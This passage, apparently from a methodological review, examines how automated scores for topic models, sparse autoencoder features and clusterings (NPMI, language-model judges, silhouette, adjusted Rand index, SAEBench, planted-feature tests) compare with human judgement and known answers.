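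The choice of reference corpus also matters. For topics from the *New York Times*, NPMI correlated with intrusion scores at 0.27 when the counts came from the newspaper itself and at 0.43 when they came from Wikipedia. But for whole models, Lau and colleagues had mostly found that matched sources did best. Readers can't compare a paper's NPMI figures with those from other papers without knowing which corpus it used.

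Hoyle and colleagues also suspected that developers had optimised the score rather than what it was meant to measure. Many neural models start from word vectors, and some common ways of learning word vectors roughly compress a table of pointwise mutual information. Such a model could score well on NPMI without describing the documents any better. This worry is reasonable, but it does not explain their own result, because the embedded topic model, which is built on word vectors, scored lowest of the three on NPMI. They also chose the settings for all three models by NPMI, which is a simpler way to overfit the score, but their experiment could not show how much that contributed.

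In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) found a sharper disagreement on specialist texts. They fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals, at three sizes each, and scored them with $C_v$. Five philosophy students then did the intruder test on 330 topics. Top2Vec had the best coherence at every size (0.72 to 0.80) but the worst intrusion accuracy, averaging 69%. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence (0.52 to 0.62) and the best intrusion accuracy, 90%. Across the six kinds of model, the rank correlation between coherence and intrusion accuracy is −0.6. $C_v$ clearly did not pick the model that these readers understood best, but six points are too few to conclude that it is misleading in general, and the confidence intervals for individual models are wide.

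Prouteau and colleagues also checked whether some models had received easier intruders. Accuracy fell slightly when the intruder was closer in meaning to the topic's own words (a correlation of −0.145), and Top2Vec and BERTopic had both probably received easier intruders. Correcting for this lowered BERTopic's score by 1.35 percentage points but did not change the ranking, in which Top2Vec came last.

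Topic diversity, another common automated score, matched human judgement better. It is the share of distinct words among the top words of all topics. To compare it with human judgement, Prouteau and colleagues invented a task in which five other students saw eight words and said whether they came from one topic or two. When there were two, the topics were close in meaning. Top2Vec had almost perfect diversity and also did best on this task. However, agreement among the students was only fair, and the models differed less than expected from their diversity scores.

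### Asking a language model instead

Once chatbots could follow instructions well enough, researchers gave them the tasks that people had been doing. Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT rate the 300 topics for which Hoyle and colleagues had collected human ratings. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.44 for NPMI in its best setting and 0.65 for agreement among the humans.

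On the intruder test, ChatGPT was right 72.2% of the time and people 71.2%, but they often succeeded on different topics. ChatGPT's accuracy on each topic had a correlation of only 0.36 with people's, slightly below NPMI's 0.40. An evaluation that reports only averages would not show that a model can match people's overall accuracy and still be a poor substitute for their judgement.

*Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics* (Rahimi, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) removes the planted intruder from the intruder test. Instead, ChatGPT names a topic's theme and lists the words that do not fit, and the score falls as the list gets longer. This version loses the main advantage of the original test, which was that each puzzle had a right answer. On a collection of newsgroup posts with 20 topics per model, LDA scored higher than the embedded topic model on ChatGPT's ratings (1.3 against 0.7) but lower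 on the new intrusion score (0.23 against 0.45).

Both of these judges read only word lists, while people who use topic models also read the documents. Stammbach and colleagues found that this matters when choosing the number of topics. They fitted LDA with 20 to 400 topics to summaries of US congressional bills that already had subject labels. ChatGPT's ratings of the word lists favoured 100 topics and did not track how well the topics matched the existing labels. The researchers then had ChatGPT label the ten documents most typical of each topic and measured how often the labels agreed. This measure favoured 20 topics, close to the 21 in the existing scheme. They had used this collection to develop their prompts, so tuning partly explains the close match, but they saw a similar pattern on Wikipedia articles.

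*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) introduces a fuller evaluation based on documents. An annotator reads 15 keywords and seven documents from a topic and writes a label for it. The annotator then reads seven more documents, chosen to range from very typical of the topic to barely related, scores how well each fits the label from 1 to 5, and ranks them. A topic does well if the annotator's scores put the documents in the same order as the model's estimates. The method works for any tool that can rank documents for each group, including clustering.

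The researchers collected answers from crowdworkers on 48 topics, eight from each of three models on each of two datasets, Wikipedia articles and the congressional bills. They also included six groups made from Wikipedia's own categories, to check that people could do the task when the groups were good. Agreement on those six was high (0.80 for the fit scores and 0.86 for the ranks, where 1 is perfect), so low agreement elsewhere probably reflects poor topics. LDA, by then more than twenty years old, did at least as well as the two newer models.

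They then gave the same tasks to language models and estimated the probability that each was at least as close to the other annotators as a randomly chosen human was. For single documents, this probability was between 0.52 and 0.71 for the larger models and as low as 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest. By this standard, several language models can replace a crowdworker.

But one crowdworker is a modest standard. The topic ranking from one annotator's fit scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the ranking from everyone else's scores on Wikipedia, and only 0.09 on the bills. The language models' rankings were roughly as good, at about 0.2 to 0.5 on Wikipedia for the larger ones and 0.1 to 0.3 on the bills. NPMI had essentially no correlation with the human rankings. Hoyle and colleagues also point out that disagreement among several people is a strong sign that a topic is poor, and a stand-in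 for a single person can't reproduce that disagreement. People evaluating a topic model would still need several human readers for the topics they plan to rely on.

### Scoring the description of a feature

Autointerpretation, the machine-written labelling of SAE features, also needs a score, and here too a language model usually supplies it. The scoring method began with single neurons and then spread to SAEs. It works as follows:

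1. Run the model over a large sample of text and collect passages on which the feature is active.
2. Show some of these passages to a language model, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to a second language model, along with new passages, some of which activate the feature and some of which do not.
4. Ask it to say which are which, and count the correct answers.

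Two versions of the third step are common. In detection, the judge sees plain passages and decides whether each one activates the feature. In fuzzing, tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the judge decides whether the highlights mark the places where the feature is active. Fuzzing is the stricter test of whether the description names the right part of a passage. But if the false highlights are placed at random, the judge may be able to spot them from their placement, as happened in Jedryszek and Crook's protein puzzles.

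A description's score depends heavily on which passages the judge sees. Suppose a feature is active on mentions of saxophones, but only in concert reviews, and its description is "mentions of saxophones". The test uses ten passages that activate the feature, all of which mention saxophones, and ten random passages that do not activate it. If one passage in 10,000 mentions a saxophone and the feature is inactive on half of those, the chance that the ten random passages include one of the inactive mentions is about 1 in 2,000. The judge will almost certainly get all twenty right, although the description is wrong for half the passages that mention saxophones. Near misses, such as passages that mention saxophones outside concert reviews, would reveal the error, but someone has to think of them or search for them.

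The choice of activating passages can hide the opposite error. If they are all among the feature's strongest, the description may fit them but not the weaker ones. The lower scores for weak activations in Paulo and Belrose's intruder test suggest that this would be common. Drawing test passages from every level of activation solves that problem, but it does not help with passages about saxophones outside concert reviews, where the feature is not active at all.

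A low score also means something different for an SAE feature than for a neuron. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, point out that a neuron is part of the model, so a description that predicts it badly is a bad description. An SAE feature is a learned approximation, so either the description or the feature could be at fault. As with NPMI on neural topic models, researchers applied an existing score to a new kind of object and kept the old interpretation.

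### Does the feature respond to similar text?

Tian and colleagues removed the description from the test. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activate it, including the ten that activate it most strongly. They gave these to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and asked for ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. For a feature active on "watermelon", the new texts might be about a fruit-eating record or a pregnancy craving. When the researchers added machine-written descriptions to the prompt, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

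They applied this to 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Only 2,061 qualified. The others were either too rare to supply 15 passages from two million tokens or often stopped being active once the passages were cut short. Most of the qualifying features had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 with an autointerpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues describe this as "many" interpretable features with poor sensitivity, which seems too strong for 6%. The figure for the whole dictionary is unknown, since the filter removed four-fifths of the sampled features and probably kept simple ones more often.

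Human judges checked whether the new texts were fair by comparing them with the original passages, without knowing where each text came from. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their features, the judges rated 79% as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real activating passages. At least some of the judges were members of the research team, and they only saw features with high autointerpretation scores, but the result makes it unlikely that poorly generated texts explain the low sensitivity.

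Low sensitivity may not always be a fault. Jedryszek and Crook's histidine feature, for example, tracked histidines in one enzyme motif. A language model that saw only histidines in the feature's examples might write new examples without the motif, and a judge who had not noticed the motif would call them indistinguishable from the originals. The feature would not activate on them, so it would get a low score for tracking a more specific pattern than the judge noticed. Sensitivity measures whether a feature covers the pattern that a reader sees in its examples, which may differ from the pattern the feature tracks.

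Some low scores do reflect a known defect, feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" stays inactive on texts about algebra because a more specific algebra feature is active instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this, since one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. Larger dictionaries have a greater number of specific features that could replace general ones in this way. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 for those with a million, and that it fell with size in all seven SAE designs they tested. Larger dictionaries tend to do better on the usual scores, reconstruction and autointerpretation, so a developer who looked only at those two would usually choose the larger dictionary and miss the drop in sensitivity.

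### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, first released in 2025, Girrbach and Akata (2026) derive the SAE's training objective from a modified version of LDA, so the comparison between SAEs and topic models may be more than an analogy.

In LDA, each word of a document comes from one topic drawn from the document's mixture. Girrbach and Akata replace the words with vectors. A document's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside a model, is the sum of many contributions plus some noise. Each contribution comes from one topic, points roughly in that topic's direction, and has a random strength. They then assume that there are very many tiny contributions, that each one points almost exactly in its topic's direction, and that the total strengths of different topics are independent. In that limit the embedding becomes

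$$
x = Wz+\varepsilon, \qquad z = s\,\theta
$$

Here the columns of $W$ are the topic directions, $\theta$ is the document's mixture of topics, $s$ is its total strength, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Finding the most probable $z$ for a given embedding, with an exponential prior on $s$ (with rate $\beta$) and a uniform prior on $\theta$, means minimising

$$
\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x-Wz\rVert_2^2+\beta\lVert z\rVert_1, \qquad z\ge 0
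$$

Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives the SAE loss from the first section, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$. The features are the topics, and a feature's activation is the weight of that topic in the document. Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are themes that combine to explain an embedding, and that researchers should not expect single features to work as controls for steering. This would fit the poor steering results in AxBench.

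The derivation shows only that you can read an SAE as a topic model. It doesn't rule out other readings, because the same loss follows from a model in which each feature's activation has its own independent exponential prior, with no documents or mixtures involved. Two of its steps are also in some tension. The simplified model relies on a parameter $\kappa$ being large, so that the weights in an embedding match the document's mixture, but the last step sets $\kappa$ to 1 to obtain the SAE's penalty.

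To compare SAEs with ordinary topic models, Girrbach and Akata needed word lists, which an SAE does not have. They froze the SAE and fitted a distribution over words for each feature, choosing the distributions that best predicted the words in each document from its active features. For images, they took the words from captions. They then represented each feature by the word vectors of its most probable words, grouped similar features with k-means, and merged each group into one topic. They report that, on standard scores, their topics were more coherent than those of strong competitors while maintaining diversity, for both text and images.

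These scores therefore apply to word lists that the researchers attached to the SAE afterwards. The merging step probably raises the scores, because it groups features whose words have similar vectors, and such words also tend to appear together, which increases coherence. The forty neural topic-model papers showed that a gain like this can go unchecked for years if nobody asks readers to judge the results.

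Zheng and colleagues (2025) adapt existing topic-modelling methods to use SAE features in place of words, and call the results mechanistic topic models. These models describe topics using descriptions of features, so a word list is no longer the natural thing to score. Besides coherence scores, Zheng and colleagues used a language model to compare two topics and pick the better one. Another language model wrote the descriptions being compared, so a fluent but wrong description, like the one Kantamneni and colleagues found on their Italian feature, could win.

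The document-based procedure from ProxAnn would suit both methods because it needs only a ranking of documents for each topic. Readers could label a topic from its most typical documents, then judge whether the label fits documents where the topic's weight is low or zero. This would identify wrong labels. It would also identify topics that miss much of their own theme, because some of their zero-weight documents would match the label.

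## Cluster validity indices and known answers

Researchers who cluster data have automated scores called validity indices. *From A-to-Z Review of Clustering Validation Indices* (Hassan, Tayfor and colleagues, 2024) counts about forty popular ones. An internal index measures how tight and well separated the groups are, using only the data and the clustering, so it works on unlabelled data. An external index measures how closely the groups match a reference answer, so it needs data whose groups are already known. Neither kind is meant to predict what a reader would think, as NPMI and language-model judges are. Methodologists mostly use external indices to find out which internal ones to trust.

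### Scoring six points

The silhouette is among the most popular internal indices. It asks of each point whether it lies closer to its own group than to the nearest other group:

$$
s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}
$$

Here $a(i)$ is the average distance from point $i$ to the other members of its group, and $b(i)$ is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A value near 1 means the point is well inside its group, 0 means it lies between two groups, and a negative value means it is closer to another group than to its own. The score of a clustering is the average over all points.

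Suppose six points, numbered 1 to 6, lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 4, 6, 7 and 8, and a program clusters them as {1,2},{3,4,5,6}. Point 3, at position 4, is at distances 2, 3 and 4 from the other points in its group, so $a=3$. Its distances to points 1 and 2 are 4 and 3, so $b=3.5$. Its silhouette is (3.5 − 3)/3.5, or about 0.14, because it is on average only slightly closer to its own group than to the other. The average silhouette over all six points is 0.65.

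Suppose the reference answer is {1,2,3},{4,5,6}. This grouping has a lower silhouette, 0.57, so anyone who chose by silhouette would reject the right answer. The index is working correctly, since point 3 is slightly closer to the right-hand group, but the reference contains information that the distances don't.

The Rand index measures how closely the program's clustering matches the reference. It is the fraction of pairs of points on which the two groupings agree, meaning that both put the two points together or both keep them apart. Both groupings put four pairs together (1–2, 4–5, 4–6 and 5–6) and keep six pairs apart (1 and 2 from each of 4, 5 and 6). They agree on 10 of the 15 pairs that six points make, so the Rand index is 0.67.

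That sounds respectable, but some of the agreement would occur by chance. The adjusted Rand index subtracts the part that chance would produce:

$$
\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{n_{\text{both}}-E}{\tfrac12(n_{\text{ref}}+n_{\text{clu}})-E},
\qquad E=\frac{n_{\text{ref}}\,n_{\text{clu}}}{n_{\text{pairs}}}
$$

The reference puts $n_{\text{ref}}=6$ pairs of points together, the clustering puts $n_{\text{clu}}=7$ together, and $n_{\text{both}}=4$ pairs are together in both. Random groupings with the same group sizes would share E = 6 × 7/15 = 2.8 pairs on average. The adjusted index is therefore (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average.

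Correcting for chance matters more as the number of groups grows. If 1,000 points are in 50 equal groups and their labels are shuffled at random, nearly every pair of points is in different groups both before and after the shuffle. The plain Rand index is therefore about 0.96, although the shuffled labels contain no information about the original groups. Without the correction, a clustering can also score higher just by having more groups.

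The adjusted index still depends only on the labels, not on where the points lie. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski, 2025) shows two clusterings of one dataset that both score 0.51, although one looks clearly worse.

### How researchers test an index

A 1985 study by Glenn Milligan and Martha Cooper became the model for later tests of cluster validity indices. They ran hierarchical clustering, which merges points step by step into fewer groups, on data with known groups, and counted how often each of 30 indices identified the right number of groups.

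Simpson and colleagues have two objections to this method. First, the clustering with the right number of groups may not be the best one. In one of their examples, which has four true groups, k-means produces a better result when it looks for three groups than for four. Second, counting only first choices lowers an index's score as much for choosing the second-best candidate as for choosing a terrible one. An earlier benchmark, which their study revises, addressed both problems by scoring every candidate clustering with an internal and an external index and correlating the two sets of scores.

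The revised benchmark covers 26 internal indices and 16,177 new artificial datasets, along with 972 easier ones from the earlier benchmark. The new datasets have 2 to 50 true groups and 2 to 200 dimensions, and some include overlapping groups or background noise. Eight algorithms clustered them: k-means, four kinds of hierarchical clustering, a Gaussian mixture model, spectral clustering, and HDBSCAN*, which finds dense regions and can leave points unassigned.

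Simpson and colleagues then set up three scenarios:

1. Each algorithm produces candidates with different numbers of groups, as when an analyst does not know how many to expect.
2. All candidates for a dataset have the same number of groups, which is the true number, 30% fewer or 30% more.
3. The researchers build the candidates themselves by merging or splitting the true groups in a fixed order. The order gives the ranking, so neither a clustering algorithm nor an external index can influence it.

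In the first two scenarios, Simpson and colleagues judge quality by a combined ranking from six external indices, including the adjusted Rand index, because each index has its own biases. In the second, they add a seventh that also takes distances into account. For each internal index, they report how often its top choice was the best candidate and how well its ranking of all candidates matched the combined one. The candidates in the third scenario are simpler than anything a real algorithm would produce, so the researchers treat that scenario only as a complement to the others.

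### Which indices did well

| Index | Chose the best candidate, easier data | Chose the best candidate, new data | Rank correlation, number of groups varies | Rank correlation, true number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 79.6% | 57.2% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Variance ratio criterion | 83.2% | 57.1% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| WB | 77.2% | 55.1% | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Point-biserial | 64.0% | 52.3% | 0.66 | 0.86 |
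| AUCC | 81.7% | 44.6% | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Ratkowsky–Lance | 21.7% | 16.3% | 0.09 | 0.68 |

The correlations are averages over the new datasets. The variance ratio criterion and WB compare the spread within groups with the spread between them. Point-biserial and AUCC measure whether pairs of points in the same group lie closer together than pairs in different groups.

On the new data, even the best index selected the best candidate only 57% of the time. The indices also ranked differently on the two collections, with AUCC falling from second to eleventh and point-biserial rising from seventeenth to sixth. An index chosen for its performance on the easier benchmark could therefore do badly on harder data, even though both collections consist of round, artificial clusters.

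The best index also depends on the algorithm that produced the candidates. The silhouette ranked candidates best for k-means, HDBSCAN* and Ward's method, a kind of hierarchical clustering that keeps the spread within groups small. CDbw, an index that also takes density into account, came first for the other three kinds of hierarchical clustering but only eleventh for spectral clustering. Overlap between groups reduced the indices' performance most. The silhouette's correlation was 0.69 over all datasets but 0.53 over those with overlap, where the WB index came first with 0.59. Unequal group sizes had much less effect.

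Fixing the number of groups in advance helps only if the number is right. When all the candidate clusterings had the true number of groups, the silhouette index picked the best one 55.5% of the time, compared with 34% when they all had too few groups and 38.7% when they all had too many. The point-biserial index picked the best one 54.4% of the time with too few groups and 31.9% with too many.

These figures may overstate how well the indices would work in practice. Simpson and colleagues removed every set of candidates in which no clustering reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.6, about 11.5% of the total. This is reasonable, since there is little sense in ranking a list of failures, but an analyst with unlabelled data can't tell when every candidate is a failure, and the index will still give one of them the highest score. The datasets also contain only round groups, so the results don't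 show how the indices handle long or curved ones, which are the main reason to use density-based indices.

In all but 13 of the 16,177 datasets, at least one index found the best candidate from at least one algorithm. This is less encouraging than it looks. With up to ten true groups, each algorithm offers about 24 candidates. If the 26 indices picked candidates independently at random for each of eight algorithms, they would all miss in only about one dataset in 7,000. An analyst also can't know which of the 26 indices to trust.

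Small benchmarks can give quite different results. Hassan and colleagues ran one clustering algorithm on a dozen or so datasets, and the CS index gave the right number of groups in 13 of 14 trials. In Simpson and colleagues' benchmark, the same index identified the best candidate in 36.3% of cases and ranked seventeenth. The studies count success differently, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

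### A correlation earned by counting groups

The Ratkowsky–Lance index divides a measure of separation by the square root of the number of groups. In the earlier benchmark, it had one of the highest correlations with the external index but was poor at choosing the best clustering. Simpson and colleagues found out why by plotting its scores. On one dataset, its correlation with the external index was 0.93, but its score simply fell as the number of groups rose.

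This works because of how researchers choose the candidates. If a dataset has two true groups and the candidate clusterings have 2 to 25, more groups nearly always means a worse clustering. Any score that falls as the number of groups rises will agree with the external index, even if the score is just the negative of the number of groups.

The fix was to calculate the correlation separately on each side of the best candidate. The Ratkowsky–Lance index had an average correlation with quality of 0.89 among candidates with too many groups and −0.26 among those with too few. Its average correlation was also positive (0.33) for datasets with ten or fewer true groups and negative (−0.44) for datasets with more. The silhouette, by contrast, had similar correlations on the two sides, 0.74 and 0.75.

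The Ratkowsky–Lance index was among the four best indices when all candidates had the same number of groups. It does contain information about quality, but comparing candidates with different numbers of groups obscures it.

### What no index can settle

In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg considered any method that receives only the distances between points and returns a grouping. He set out three properties that such a method might reasonably have:

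- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number, as in a change from miles to kilometres, leaves the grouping unchanged.
- **Richness:** every possible grouping is the answer for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** if you shrink distances inside the groups and stretch distances between them, the grouping stays the same.

Kleinberg proved that no method has all three. By richness, some set of distances makes the method put every point in its own group. We can multiply any other set of distances by a number so large that every distance exceeds the matching one in the first set. Consistency requires the method to put every point in its own group for these larger distances too, because all the distances in the first set were between groups and have only grown. Scale invariance requires the same answer for the distances before the multiplication. The method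 therefore gives the same answer for all data, which contradicts richness.

Any two of the properties can hold together. For example, a method that keeps joining the two groups with the closest members until k groups remain has scale invariance and consistency, but it lacks richness because it always returns k groups. Consistency is the most doubtful of the three. If you squeeze the two halves of a group into tight clumps without changing the distance between the clumps, no distance inside the group grows, but most people would now see two groups.

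Margareta Ackerman and Shai Ben-David replied in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008) by stating the requirements for a score instead of a method. For a score, consistency means only that the changed distances must not lower the score of the original grouping. Another grouping may gain more and become the new best, as the two clumps would. This removes the contradiction, and they give examples of scores that meet all the requirements.

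The silhouette satisfies at least two of these axioms. It depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $b$, so changing units has no effect, and shrinking distances within groups while stretching those between them can't lower it. The axioms rule out incoherent scores, but many scores that satisfy them rank different groupings as best.

External indices avoid this problem only if the reference is the one right answer. Ines Färber and colleagues argued in *On Using Class-Labels in Evaluation of Clusterings* (2010) that class labels are often not the only right answer. A class may contain several natural groups, two classes may form a single group, and an algorithm that finds a different but equally good division scores lower. The statistician Christian Hennig argued in *What Are the True Clusters?* (2015) that which clusters count as true depends on the context and on what the clustering is for. Simpson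 and colleagues accept that a dataset can have several valid groupings, but they take their labels from the distributions that generated the data, which they consider a fair standard for indices that define a group statistically.

### Internal scores for a feature dictionary

Researchers usually report two numbers for a sparse autoencoder before anything else, and both are internal indices. The first is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

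$$
\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}
$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average activation scores 0. The second number, L0, is the average number of features active on a token. A lower L0 is better because a short list of features is easier to follow than a long one.

Explained variance resembles the tightness of clusters, which improves whenever k-means uses more groups. An SAE with more active features (a higher L0) can use more pieces to rebuild each vector, so its explained variance tends to rise. Comparing explained variance between dictionaries with different L0 is therefore as misleading as comparing the Ratkowsky–Lance index across different numbers of groups. To avoid this, researchers plot explained variance against L0 and compare dictionaries at the same L0. Unlike the silhouette,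 which can fall when there are too many groups, this curve has no peak to indicate how many features a dictionary should have.

Neither number measures individual features. The reconstruction is a sum, and many sets of directions can add up to nearly the same vector, so we can't tell from explained variance which set the model uses, if any.

### External scores for a feature dictionary

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used collection of tests for SAEs, adds tasks for which people have labels. Besides reconstruction and autointerpretation, it includes the following:

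| Task | What the researchers do | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Find the one or few features that best separate labelled texts, then train a small classifier on them | Single features line up with a known concept |
| RAVEL | Swap feature values between two subjects, such as Paris and Tokyo, and see which facts change | Separate features carry separate facts |
| Spurious correlation removal | Switch off features tied to a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions | The classifier stops relying on the cue |
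| Targeted probe perturbation | Switch off the features tied to one class | Only that class becomes harder to detect |
| Unlearning | Suppress features tied to dangerous knowledge | The model loses that knowledge and keeps the rest |
| Feature absorption | Check features for a word's first letter on words where they should be active | General features have few gaps |

RAVEL shows how many steps such a score can involve. The model reads a statement about Paris, and the SAE turns the activations at "Paris" into features. The researchers train a mask that selects which feature values to replace with those from "Tokyo", and then turn the result back into activations. If the edit worked, the model should now say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it leaves the others alone. Because the mask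 is trained on labelled examples, a good score may be partly due to that training and not to the SAE's dictionary.

Sparse probing, like the plain Rand index, can give high scores by chance, because some of the tens of thousands of features will happen to match a labelled concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and reports that dictionaries with partly random weights score nearly as well as trained ones on sparse probing and RAVEL.

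Klotz and Fraga Dantas correct for chance when comparing image features with human annotations. They treat each feature as on or off for each image and use F1 to measure how well it matches an annotated attribute, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. They then subtract the score that an SAE with untrained random weights gets under the same procedure. The untrained score rises with dictionary size, so without this step a larger dictionary would look better just because it has more features that could match by chance.

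Like the adjusted Rand index, their correction subtracts the chance score, but it doesn't rescale the result, so the highest possible score falls as the untrained baseline rises. This puts larger dictionaries at a slight disadvantage and may explain part of the drop in scores they found for some designs at larger sizes.

A concept may also be spread over several features. Klotz and Fraga Dantas pick the best-matching feature, set aside the images it accounts for, and look for another feature that matches what is left. They stop after three features or as soon as the overall match no longer improves. The combination counts as active if any of its features is active. This rule suits a concept that the SAE has split into varieties, such as white striped bellies and brown striped bellies, but it doesn't suit their own example, in which one feature detects stripes and another detects bellies.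 Detecting a striped belly requires both features to be active.

The match score measures whether a feature and a label occur together, which may be only because of the background of the photographs. The test on edited image pairs goes further, because its score rises when the matched features switch on or off along with the edited attribute or the removed object. This score is close to zero with untrained weights, but a structural score that compares which images lie near each other before and after encoding was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

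The two external scores didn't always agree. For SAEs that keep a fixed number of active features for each image (TopK), the match with bird attributes kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the score on edited images peaked early and then dropped sharply. On photographs of everyday scenes, the correlation between the two scores was near zero or negative. Klotz and Fraga Dantas conclude that moderate dictionary sizes are best. But their largest dictionary had 4,096 features, which is small compared with those used for language models, and what counts as moderate probably depends on the model and data.

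Even a good match leaves most of the information unaccounted for. Classifiers trained directly on the image model's output recovered the attributes far better than any of the dictionaries did. The quality and detail of the annotations also limit the score.

### Planting 3,200 features

Researchers who test clustering indices avoid the problem of incomplete labels by generating the data themselves. Korznikov and colleagues did the same for SAEs. They drew 3,200 directions at random in a space of 100 dimensions and treated them as the true features. Each artificial activation is a sum of a few of them:

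$$
x=\sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i
$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is a random strength. About 20 features are active in each vector. In one version, every feature is active with the same probability, 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities range from about 0.000003 to 0.06, with many rare features and few common ones, as researchers find in real dictionaries.

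The researchers trained four SAE designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) on these vectors. They gave each design the correct number of features, 3,200, and the correct target for active features, 20. Neither value is known for a real model. To measure recovery, they found the dictionary direction closest to each true direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the equal-probability version, they report matches above 0.8. A similarity of 0.8 is a demanding standard, because the closest of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions would reach only about 0.35.

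| Version | Explained variance | TopK recovered | The other three recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | About 0.67 for the other three | 99.9% | Almost nothing (BatchTopK: 3 of 3,200) |
| Long tail of rare features | About 0.71 for all four | 43% | 7–9% |

In the long-tailed version, explained variance was about the same for all four designs, although one had found around five times as many features as the others, so this internal index couldn't be used to choose between them. In the equal-probability version, BatchTopK reconstructed two-thirds of the variation while finding almost none of the true directions. With 32 directions for every dimension, many combinations of 20 wrong directions come close to the right vector.

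In the long-tailed version, almost all the features that the SAEs recovered were among the most common. With the probabilities that the researchers used, the most common 7–9% of features account for roughly 50–59% of all the times any feature is active, and the top 43% account for almost 99%. Missing a rare feature therefore adds very little to the reconstruction error, so training puts little pressure on an SAE to learn it. That may be acceptable for summarizing the activations, but the rare features may well be the interesting ones for someone who wants to discover things.

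### How far planted data resemble real activations

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their planted features are independent, while those in real networks are correlated. They argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, so it is informative that three designs failed this easy one. This is reasonable for correlation, but the planted data may be harder than real activations in another way. They have 20 active features for 100 dimensions, a ratio of 20%. The same researchers' SAEs for Gemma 2 2B use 80 to 320 active features for 2,304 dimensions, or 3.5% to 14%. If those settings are close to the true number of active features, which nobody knows, real features interfere with one another less than the planted ones do.

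They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, the artificial benchmark from the first section, whose features are correlated. TopK again recovered features best, with an average similarity to the true directions of 0.64 at 20 active features and 0.83 at 100. The other designs ranged from 0.31 to 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues take this to confirm that high explained variance can go with poor recovery, and in absolute terms the results support them. BatchTopK, for example, explained 89% of the variance but had an average similarity of 0.49.

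But explained variance does much better on the same results if you judge it as Simpson and colleagues judge an index, by how well it ranks the candidates. It ranks the eight runs in almost exactly the order of their recovery, with a rank correlation of about 0.98, and the order is the same when the number of active features is held at 20. So explained variance failed to separate the designs on one set of planted data but ranked them well on another. Eight runs are few, and they don't show how explained variance behaves on real activations, but the result suggests that it is more useful for comparing similar dictionaries than for confirming that a single dictionary is good.

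Korznikov and colleagues consider TopK's success an artefact of the simplified setup, because partly random versions of TopK scored about as well as the trained one on the benchmark tasks when run on real activations. But if, as they argue, those tasks can't detect whether an SAE has found the true features, equal scores don't show that TopK failed to find them.

Planted data also assume what most needs testing, that a model's activations are sums of a few directions from a fixed list. SAEs are built on this assumption, and the formula for $x$ generates data that satisfy it. Simpson and colleagues' round clusters suit the silhouette in the same way. The poor recovery by three SAE designs is worth taking seriously because it occurred even though their assumptions held. Success on such data would show only that an SAE can find features of this kind if the model has them.

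## Random baselines and structure found in noise

Planted data show whether a tool can find structure that exists, but researchers also need to know what it produces when there is none, because most exploratory tools never return an empty answer. K-means divides any data into k groups, and its fit can improve as k grows even when the data have no groups. If points are spread evenly along a line, splitting them into halves cuts the total squared distance to the group centers to a quarter of its original value, and splitting them into thirds cuts it to a ninth.

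The usual remedy is to compare against a null baseline by running the same procedure on data or a model that lacks the structure of interest and seeing how much of the result remains. The difficult part is deciding what the baseline should lack.

### The gap statistic

Let $W_k$ be the within-cluster dispersion, the sum of squared distances from each point to the centre of its group when there are $k$ groups. It tends to fall as $k$ grows. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) call it statistical folklore that the right $k$ is at the "elbow", where the curve flattens. But points spread evenly along a line also produce a curve that drops steeply and then flattens ($W_k/W_1$ = 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 for $k$ = 1 to 4), so an elbow alone is poor evidence of groups.

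Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed comparing the curve with the one that groupless data would produce. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cluster the real data for each k and record $\log W_k$.
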